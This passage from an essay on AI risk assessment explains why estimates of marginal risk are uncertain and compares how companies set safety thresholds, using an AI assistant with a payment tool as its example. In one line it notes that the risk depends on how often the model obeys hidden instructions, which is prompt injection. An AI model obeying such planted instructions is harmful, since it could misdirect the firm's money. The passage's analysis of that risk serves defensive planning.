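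Marginal risk makes this worse because it is the difference between two guesses. If the assistant's £5,000 is 10% too low and the clerk's £4,000 is 10% too high, the real difference is about £1,900. If the errors are reversed, it is about £100. Two fairly good estimates can therefore give a bad estimate of the difference, and a manager who sees only "+£1,000" can't tell how unreliable it is.

Touzet and colleagues accept that numerical estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. The British government's National Risk Register compares threats ranging from pandemics to cyber attacks by placing them in categories of likelihood and impact. The manager could do something similar, to avoid implying that the estimate is precise enough to distinguish £1,000 from £1,200.

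But a manager who avoids numbers and calls the payment tool "low risk" is still guessing about attackers, the model and the clerk, and nobody else can tell which guess to question. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that when assessors do not document their assumptions, others cannot verify the scope and limits of their safety claims.

Some AI companies' safety policies set vague thresholds. In the policies that Jackson and colleagues compare, Microsoft sets a threshold at "meaningful uplift" to an attacker and Amazon at "material uplift". Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model had crossed either one. Magic, which builds coding models, sets one threshold at making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find previously unknown flaws. Ten may be the wrong figure, but reviewers could test whether a model had reached it.

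The critics are right that the manager should report a range and the assumption that matters most. For instance, the payment tool might save up to £1,800 a year or cost up to £8,000, depending mainly on how often the model obeys hidden instructions. This is less satisfying than +£1,000, but the firm can see from it what to test before granting the tool. Some findings also don't depend on the exact figures. For example, an assistant that can answer the bank's security question by email should not be able to change where the money goes, whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10%.
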